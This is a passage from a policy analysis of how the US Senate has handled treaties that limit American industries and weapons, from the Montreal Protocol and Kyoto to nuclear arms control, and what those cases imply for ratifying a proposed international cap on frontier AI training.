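The Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses in the United States from unreasonable searches, including searches under a treaty. The chemical weapons statute therefore requires a warrant when an owner refuses entry. For a routine inspection, the government does not need evidence of wrongdoing, and a judge must issue an administrative warrant if it shows, among other things, that the site is subject to inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, for which the government needs probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law and a specific description of what officials will search. Wilfully blocking an authorised inspection is illegal.

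Congress could probably adapt the administrative warrant used for chemical weapons inspections to cover regular visits to registered data centres. It is less clear that Congress could authorise permanent monitoring, because those warrants state when an inspection will begin and end, while the Scher draft would keep cameras and other equipment in place indefinitely. The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards.

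Challenge inspections are the hardest to fit within these rules. The Scher draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. If China accused an American company on the basis of secret intelligence and refused to share it, American officials might have no evidence to show a judge. The United States would then have to violate its Constitution or miss the deadline. Congress could try to avoid this by requiring companies to consent to inspections in advance to get a licence to run a large cluster. Companies could challenge that requirement in court, and it would not cover a site whose operator had never applied for a licence.

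## Treaties that restrict American industries

Inspections take staff time and reduce a company's privacy, but a limit on frontier AI would stop companies from making a product they want to sell. The Senate has approved two treaties that restricted American manufacturers in this way: the Montreal Protocol in 1988, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its Kigali Amendment in 2022, on refrigerants that warm the climate. Both times, the leading producers had substitutes to sell or would soon have them. Most companies saw no such benefit in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and no president sent it to the Senate. The Law of the Sea Convention has had broad business support for decades, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

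### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs break down ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Americans then used nearly half of the world's CFCs. Shoppers soon halved their purchases of aerosols, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to adopt the same ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went much further and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade.

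Ronald Reagan's cabinet disagreed about the CFC cuts. The Interior Department and the White House budget office opposed them, while the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported them. Papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the president's economic advisers helped to settle the argument in May 1987. They calculated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 990,000 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut also looked worthwhile. The State Department also argued that without a treaty, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone. Reagan overruled the opponents in June.

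The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, or about $170 for every dollar spent (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefit would still have been $1,373 billion. These totals give a lot of weight to skin cancers as far off as 2165, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would have far exceeded the costs. The United States therefore had no reason to cheat, and it needed other countries to join mainly because their growing emissions would eventually have cancelled out its own cuts.

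Reagan sent the Montreal Protocol to the Senate on 21 December 1987, according to the EPA's *President Reagan on Montreal Protocol Ratification* (1987). The Senate approved it twelve weeks later by 83 votes to none (Voteview, vote 467). The average wait for multilateral treaties is about two years.

The science was incomplete when governments made these decisions. British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine had caused it. Aircraft measurements linked the loss to chlorine only after countries had adopted the protocol. On 15 March 1988, the day after the Senate vote, a panel reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The United States had acted on a plausible theory, an alarming and unexplained observation, and a harm that people could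 easily picture.

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and sold $600 million worth a year. It led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986, according to Smith (1998). That September it publicly supported an international limit on production.

In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) attribute the change largely to profit. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not buy substitutes while CFCs remained cheap, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs everywhere. The higher price mattered little to most buyers because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont's managers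 also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty.

Smith describes DuPont as pressing for a quick and stronger agreement from 1986 to 1988, but contemporary news reports show more reluctance. In September 1987 a company spokeswoman said a treaty did not need to impose cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still refused to stop production. The company called for a complete phase-out on 24 March, ten days after the Senate vote on the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 in 1987 for cuts of at least half, when DuPont wanted only a freeze. DuPont's main contribution was to stop fighting limits altogether in 1986, which deprived opponents of their most important ally.

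The treaty also protected companies in member countries from competitors in countries that had not joined. It restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with those countries, as State Department official Melvyn Levitsky noted in a 1988 memo. DuPont had worried that production would otherwise move there.

DuPont got less than it hoped for. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Congress taxed the extra profits companies made on scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell. A company that supports a modest first limit therefore has reason to worry that a stricter one will follow.

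### Kyoto and the Byrd-Hagel resolution

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008 to 2012. The Senate had stated its terms in advance. On 25 July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a non-binding resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The text, published by the U.S. Congress, told the president not to sign an agreement that failed either of two tests:

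1. If it set new limits for industrial countries, it also had to set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period.
2. It must not seriously harm the American economy.

Kyoto failed the first test because it set no emissions limits for China or India. The Montreal Protocol would have failed it too, since it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. But those countries used few CFCs in 1987, and the cuts were cheap for Americans. By 1997 China was already the second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases, so exempting it would both weaken the treaty and help its manufacturers compete with American ones. Byrd made both complaints in the Congressional Record, where he warned of a serious impact on American industry from a protocol that might not address the threat of climate change.

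The answer to the second test depended on whose estimates were used. The Clinton administration forecast that the average household would pay $70 to $110 more a year for energy. Its Energy Department expected petrol to rise from $1.39 to as much as $1.91 a gallon. An industry-funded study predicted 2.4 million lost jobs and a cost of $2,700 per household, which Sunstein considers wildly inflated. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the total American cost at $325 billion if industrial countries could trade emission permits, and the American benefit at $12 billion. The benefit was small because, by their estimate, the protocol would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

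The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but Bill Clinton promised not to seek the Senate's consent without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. Congress barred the EPA from spending money to carry out the protocol, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Barack Obama later joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote.

Sunstein concludes that a rough calculation of national costs and benefits decided both treaties. The Kyoto figures cannot have driven the 1997 vote, however, because Nordhaus and Boyer published them in 2000. On the day of the vote, the former congressman Jack Kemp was still complaining, in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), that the administration had not produced the economic model it had promised. Senators were acting on a general impression that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little. Sunstein accepts this and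 claims only that such impressions mattered. When the Environmental Law Reporter republished Sunstein's article in 2008, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison played down real differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis was an unreliable guide.

### The Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The United States must cut its production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036.

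Some Republicans urged Trump to send the amendment to the Senate during his first term, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Joe Biden sent it in 2021. On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds majority required with four senators absent. Of the senators present, every Democrat and 21 of the 48 Republicans voted for it, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2022).

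Most of those Republicans would not have voted for a general climate treaty. This one had unusual advantages:

- American companies led in the substitutes. The Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, told senators that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard, as Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* reported.
- Staying out would have cost exports. Countries that had not ratified by 2033 would lose some access to foreign markets, according to Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment*.
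- Congress had already ordered the same cuts in a 2020 law. Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the environment committee, gave this as her reason for supporting ratification.

China came up constantly in the debate over the Kigali Amendment. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had written the bill behind the 2020 law, argued that the amendment would keep China from dumping outdated products on the American market (Kennedy's office, *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*, 2022). Before the final vote, senators agreed by 96 to 0 to declare that China was not a developing country. They also required the secretary of state to propose ending its special treatment under the protocol. The Senate approved the amendment even though China still had that treatment.

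The politics of HFCs still depend on what companies have invested in. In May 2026 the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years before new equipment must use cleaner coolants, although it left the national cap on HFCs in place. American manufacturers that had rebuilt their production lines objected. John Hurst, who runs a trade group for them, said the delay rewarded foreign companies that had not invested (Chemnick 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). One Georgia manufacturer has since sued the EPA to get the rules loosened further (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

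### The Law of the Sea Convention

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 covers navigation, fishing, coastal waters and mining on the deep seabed, beyond any country's territory. Reagan refused to sign it because of the mining rules. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites of equal value, and a new International Seabed Authority would reserve one of them for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, the private miner would have to sell it on fair commercial terms. The convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Three-quarters of the member countries could later change the mining rules without American consent.

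Governments renegotiated these provisions in 1994. The new agreement removed the forced sale of technology and the production limits, ended the members' duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and set aside the procedure for changing the rules over a member's objection. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the original treaty that October.

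The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea unanimously in 2004 and by 17 votes to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it either time. In 2012 the Navy, the Chamber of Commerce and the oil industry all supported it, but by that July 34 Republican senators had declared that they would vote against it, just enough to block it.

Opponents also objected to what they saw as an international tax. Under the convention, countries that drill for oil on the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must eventually pay up to 7% of the value of production, which the Authority distributes to other members. Opponents also feared lawsuits in international tribunals, and argued that the United States already had the convention's navigation rights under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through long practice. Oil companies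 wanted the convention even though the payments would be based on their output, because it would secure their legal claim to the seabed. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law, without the Authority's approval.

*The United States and Multilateral Treaties* (Thimm 2016) lists every president from Reagan to Obama as a supporter of the convention. This overstates the support of Reagan, who accepted most of it but rejected the mining rules. Still, Thimm is right that "national interest" does little to explain why a treaty with so many official supporters failed.

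### Three explanations

The United States might accept a treaty when it gains more than it loses, when its leading companies gain an advantage, or when the treaty doesn't offend politicians who oppose international authority on principle.

| Treaty | Result | Expected national gain | Leading companies | Objections to international authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Approved 83–0 | Very large | Accepted a cap, later a phase-out | Weak |
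| Kyoto Protocol | Never sent to the Senate | Negative, by influential estimates | Mostly against | Present, but cannot explain a 95–0 vote |
| Kigali Amendment | Approved 69–27 | Less warming, more exports | In favour | Weak, since US law already required the cuts |
| Law of the Sea | No vote in the full Senate | Positive, according to most presidents and the Navy | In favour after 1994 | Decisive |

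The first two explanations are hard to separate because they predict the same outcome for most of these treaties. The Montreal Protocol is the best case for telling them apart. The government wanted deeper cuts than DuPont did and later taxed the company's profits, so it was plainly doing more than serving the country's largest producer. But in none of these cases did the Senate approve a costly limit over the united opposition of the affected industry.

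Neither explanation works for the Law of the Sea after 1994. The disability convention that the Senate rejected in 2012 is an even clearer example because, as Thimm notes, it required practically no change in American policy. Thimm attributes such failures to the number of people in the American system who can stop a treaty. That fits the third explanation, since a belief held by only a third of senators can decide the result.

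### Who would gain from limits on AI

The training cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would pass the first Byrd-Hagel test because it applies to both China and the United States. A version that gave China extra years would have little chance, given the 96 to 0 vote on China's status. The draft would almost certainly fail the second test because it would harm American AI companies.

An official might accept that cost if the benefit were large enough. Suppose a cap cost the United States $1 trillion. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, and the cap would break even if it reduced the probability of that loss by 1 in 3,400. People who take the danger seriously will think a cap could easily do this, but those who think the danger is imaginary will expect no reduction at all. Neither group can start from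 observed rates of harm, as the EPA could with skin cancer.

A large danger is also not enough by itself to persuade the United States to accept a treaty. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, but Kyoto would have prevented very little of it. An AI cap that missed secret projects would have the same defect. If the United States restricted AI alone, it would achieve less than it did by restricting CFCs alone, because Chinese developers might catch up within months.

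Weaker common rules would benefit more companies. American developers that already report safety incidents under state laws would gain if Chinese rivals had to do the same, much as American chemical companies stood to gain when Washington asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban. Licensing could favour large developers, which can afford the paperwork, over start-ups.

A strict cap would help a few companies too. Businesses that build products on existing models would no longer risk losing their market to the next release. The leading developers would face less competition for their current models but would give up the sales they expected from future ones. Nvidia would lose chip sales and have little to replace them.

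DuPont could give up CFCs because another chemical did the same job. AI developers could switch to specialised systems for medicine or driving, for which the Scher draft allows exceptions, and to better products based on existing models. These might satisfy a hospital or a haulage company, but they would not replace the next general-purpose model, because customers would pay for its greater abilities, which are also the source of the danger. A true substitute would be a way to build equally capable models that inspectors could confirm were safe. A company that owned such a method would have the same reason DuPont had to want the alternatives banned, but nobody has demonstrated one.

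Senate opposition to the Law of the Sea convention suggests that some senators would object to the international agency even with a substitute. The Scher draft gives the United States a veto, which is stronger protection than the council seat it won in 1994, but 34 senators opposed the convention in 2012 despite that seat.

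## Arms limits agreed with a rival

The United States has several times agreed with a rival to limit a weapon that both were building. It agreed to limit battleships with Britain and Japan in 1922, and nuclear tests and then nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union from 1963. These agreements are a closer guide to frontier AI than the refrigerant agreements, because each side feared that the other would cheat and gain a military advantage. Other attempts failed, including an American offer in 1946 to give up its nuclear monopoly and a test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

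### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War the United States could have outbuilt every other navy. In 1919 President Wilson proposed more than 50 new front-line ships, enough to overtake the British, as Somogyi and Blanton recount in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022). But the economy fell into recession, and voters did not want to pay for the ships. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, Warren Harding's secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 large American warships that were new or unfinished. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, his proposals would save the country hundreds of millions of dollars.

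The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. The US Navy had wanted to hold Japan to half the American tonnage, while Japan had asked for seven-tenths. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew its delegates would settle for six-tenths. In exchange for Japan accepting the lower ratio, Britain and the United States promised not to build new naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The treaty provided for no inspections, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide.

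Harding also prepared the Senate, which had rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1920. He put its Republican and Democratic leaders on the delegation and told senators that the naval treaty was "in accordance with your expressed wish". They approved it by 74 votes to 1, according to *New Treaties*, a press cable from March 1922.

The limits held for more than a decade, but competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty did not cap in number. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes any binding AI agreement, treats this as a warning, arguing that the countries that kept to the treaty had planned their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised.

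Japan gained from leaving, since it could then build better carriers, but the treaty was not the main reason the American fleet was small. The United States had not built up to its treaty limits by the early 1930s, and Somogyi and Blanton note that it was slow to add carriers after Japan pulled out. The treaty had also encouraged the US Navy to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers, the type of ship that mattered most in the Pacific war.

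### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee proposed giving them up in stages. Under its plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. The report, drafted by experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed.

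President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch toughened the plan so that violators were sure to be punished and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step, before the United States had given up anything comparable.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries destroying their bombs within three months and working out the checks afterwards. His plan also kept the veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's version by ten votes to none (the Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints a press report of the vote). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Baruch's plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

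Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that there were enough separate causes to sink it several times over. Three of them matter most for AI:

- Somebody had to go first. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.
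- Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union's military weaknesses. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in any case.
- Neither government wanted a deal enough to take risks for it. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials thought that their monopoly gave them diplomatic power and would last for years.

The third belief was wrong. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

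The plan's drafters seem to have been sincere. But by the middle of 1946, the administration had lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* adds that Washington would not give up the bomb without adequate controls because it was bringing its troops home and feared the Soviet army in Europe. The episode shows that an American government could propose giving up a decisive lead, but not that it would have given up that lead on terms its rival could accept.

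### From Cuba to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island until Moscow agreed to remove them. President Kennedy later put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke cites this estimate to explain why governments then accepted unusually strict controls.

The hotline came first, in June 1963. The Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* shows that both countries had proposed better communications between leaders in the spring and summer of 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, as part of larger disarmament packages. After the crisis, Washington suggested agreeing on individual measures instead. The two sides later used the line to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

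Talks on a test ban began in 1955 and repeatedly stalled over inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and Moscow thought inspectors would be spies. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the deadlock lasted another eight months, according to *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished in 12 days (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

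The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and most of his party's senators supported it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on a large programme of underground testing in return for their support, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

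Allison's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* also concludes that avoiding another such crisis meant stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the Senate approved it in March 1969 by 83 to 15. It let the United States keep its arsenal in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, while countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to get them. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together. Rivals may find it easier to restrict everyone else than to restrict each other, and the same could be true of AI.

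### Do crises produce agreements?

*Do more nukes really mean more nuclear crises?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015) lists the occasions from 1960 to 1983 when either superpower put its nuclear forces on alert. There is a strong case that the Cuban alert led to a binding agreement within a year, in 1963, but not that any of the others did. People who expect a serious AI accident to make a treaty possible often have that agreement in mind, though the other crises give less reason to expect one.

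In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Berlin crisis of 1961 ended with the Soviet Union resuming nuclear tests. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the first talks on limiting missiles by more than a year. The two countries did sign arms agreements nine months after the alert of 1973, but those came out of talks already under way. In November 1983 the Soviet Union went on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, and walked out of negotiations on missiles in Europe.

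Crises have also stopped agreements near completion and talks that had barely begun. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended any chance that the Senate would approve the SALT II missile treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States broke off strategic talks with Russia. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* suggests that the period after that war could bring a thaw like the one after the Cuban missile crisis, but the war was still going on in late 2026.

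The Cuban missile crisis differed from most of these crises because the danger was nuclear war itself, and it frightened both leaders at once. Negotiators also had proposals ready, including one that needed no inspectors. An AI accident could frighten leaders just as much, but if nobody had already worked out a limit and a way to check it, the fear might fade before negotiators finished drafting an agreement. An attack by one country's AI on the other would probably resemble the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan more than the Cuban crisis.

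### Counting missiles

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both sides could survive a first strike and retaliate. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. They and their successors, the START negotiations, produced most of the agreements below.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | Senate vote |
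|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | Satellites and other national means | 88–2 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | The same | Both houses passed a law |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers | The same | None |
| INF, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (banned) | The same, plus inspections | 93–5 |
| START I, 1991 | Launchers, bombers and the warheads assigned to them | The same, plus data from missile tests | 93–6 |
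| START II, 1993 | Warheads, with a ban on multiple-warhead land missiles | START I's system and extra inspections | 87–4, but never took effect |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Deployed long-range warheads | Nothing of its own | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | National means and up to 18 inspections a year | 71–26 |

The early agreements limited launchers that satellites could see. Silos are visible from above and missile submarines have to come into port, so each country could count the other's launchers without permission. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to each missile.

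SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and better technology. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, persuaded Congress to demand that any later treaty set US limits no lower than Soviet ones. Equal ceilings then became the norm.

START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. They chose a missile at a base, and the host removed its nose cone and showed them the warheads under covers that hid the design. The treaty's final limits were 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

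Senators supported these treaties for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful limits served several purposes at once: disarmament, a more stable balance and American advantage. The ABM Treaty is its main example. Presidents also bought support with new weapons spending. To win votes for New START, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Even so, 26 senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

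### Reagan's change of course

As a candidate, Ronald Reagan called SALT II "fatally flawed". As president he began a huge military build-up, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an evil empire. In December 1987 he signed the INF treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. American inspectors moved to the Urals to monitor the gate of a missile factory, and Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to do the same.

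The reversal was less complete than it looks. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the treaty followed a proposal he had made in 1981 to remove all such missiles. Many people thought at the time that he had designed it for Moscow to refuse. What changed most was the other side. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, accepted larger Soviet cuts and on-site inspections, and in 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan first give up his planned missile defences. (When Moscow accepted intrusive inspections, Washington dropped its own demand to visit any suspected site, partly to protect American defence plants.)

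A president's hostile speeches are therefore weak evidence about what he would sign if the rival offered much more. Reagan's reputation also helped him at home, because conservatives found it hard to accuse him of weakness. Trump might have the same advantage with an AI agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that he said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. Two months earlier, he had been reluctant to add any. But unlike Reagan, who made a specific proposal in his first year in office, Trump has proposed no limit on AI.

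### The test ban that the Senate rejected

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, and he sent it to the Senate in 1997. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 51 votes against and 48 in favour, which was 19 short of the two-thirds it needed. Four Republicans voted for it. No Democrat voted against it, though Robert Byrd, who objected to the rushed debate, voted "present".

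Opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban. The treaty's worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations, still under construction, was meant to detect explosions of about a kiloton or more. A country might escape detection by testing smaller devices, or by muffling a larger explosion in a big underground cavity. Shortly before the vote, the CIA concluded that it could not monitor very small tests well enough to be sure that Russia was complying. An on-site inspection needed the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would be of little military use, especially to countries with no experience of testing.

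The second doubt concerned American weapons. The United States had not tested since 1992 and was spending about $4.5 billion a year to check its ageing warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators the stockpile was safe and reliable, but they could not promise the new methods would always work. Six former defence secretaries opposed the treaty for this reason. The Joint Chiefs supported it, and Clinton promised to withdraw if the country needed to test again.

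Party tactics decided when the Senate voted on the test ban treaty and probably made the defeat heavier. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to hold hearings on it because he wanted Clinton to submit the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the ABM Treaty first. In September 1999 Democrats threatened to hold up the Senate's business until it took up the treaty. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, unexpectedly offered them a vote within about two weeks. His colleagues had quietly gathered more than the 34 votes needed to defeat it.

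Democrats agreed to the vote before counting how many senators were on their side. They then realised they would lose, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter asking for a delay. But postponing the vote required unanimous consent, and a few conservatives refused. Eight months earlier, the same Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial, and many Republicans did not want to help him.

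It is hard to say which of these causes was decisive. With more time, some of the 62 senators might have voted for the treaty, but Clinton would still have needed many more Republicans than the four he got. The treaty also offered an advantage to the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests to China's 45, but this did not persuade senators who doubted that cheating could be detected. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel judged both doubts manageable, but no president has asked for another vote. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi* noted that it was unclear whether he meant explosive tests.

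### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

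Instead Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His officials wanted it to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and to include China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. RFE/RL (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China replied that the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were far larger, should cut theirs first. American officials met Russian and then Chinese counterparts in Geneva later that month, but no negotiations followed.

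On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits or timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. That morning Trump had told Fox News that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) counted it as a hopeful sign that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, was more sceptical in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), pointing out that the five main nuclear powers already have a dialogue, which has produced no tangible arms control in 16 years.

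Trump has talked about nuclear disarmament since his first term, yet he let Russia's offer lapse even though it would have required him only to stay at existing levels. His administration has shown much less interest in limiting AI, so this nuclear record is discouraging for AI limits. It also suggests that Washington would demand China's participation in any AI limit from the start.

### Which conditions hold for AI

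The agreements that worked all left the two sides roughly equal or protected an American advantage. They limited objects that people could count, and each country could do much of the checking by itself. A president also pushed for each agreement.

The United States and China are close to parity in AI, but that may not make limits easier to agree. Under SALT, each side could stop building missiles and still destroy the other. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has found such a plateau for AI. A small lead in AI might therefore matter a great deal, and a common cap on training would let China catch up. A ratio like the one the Washington Naval Treaty set for battleships could protect an American lead in chips, but Japan resented its ratio and left the treaty.

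Inspectors can count chips and large data centres, so the R Street Institute's claim that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage is too strong. However, the number of chips does not show how capable a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm, while no comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI system might do. Tonnage and launchers were imperfect measures too. Naval competition moved to cruisers and missile competition to extra warheads, and AI developers could similarly move to better algorithms.

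On its own, a country can monitor only the largest data centres, which satellites can find but cannot see inside. Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban solved a similar problem by leaving out the tests they could not check. An AI agreement on that model would cap the largest data centres and ignore small clusters. It would have a better chance in the Senate than the Scher draft, but it would miss smaller secret projects.

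In December 2026, the president was not committed to such limits. Harding also had an incentive that no president would have with AI, because cancelling battleships saved public money, while a cap on training would cost private companies revenue. A frightened president might accept that cost, as Kennedy accepted political risks after the Cuban missile crisis. The time needed to negotiate is another problem. Reagan needed six years to turn his 1981 proposal into a treaty, and in late 2026 some forecasters expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers within about a year.

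## Withdrawal and compliance after joining

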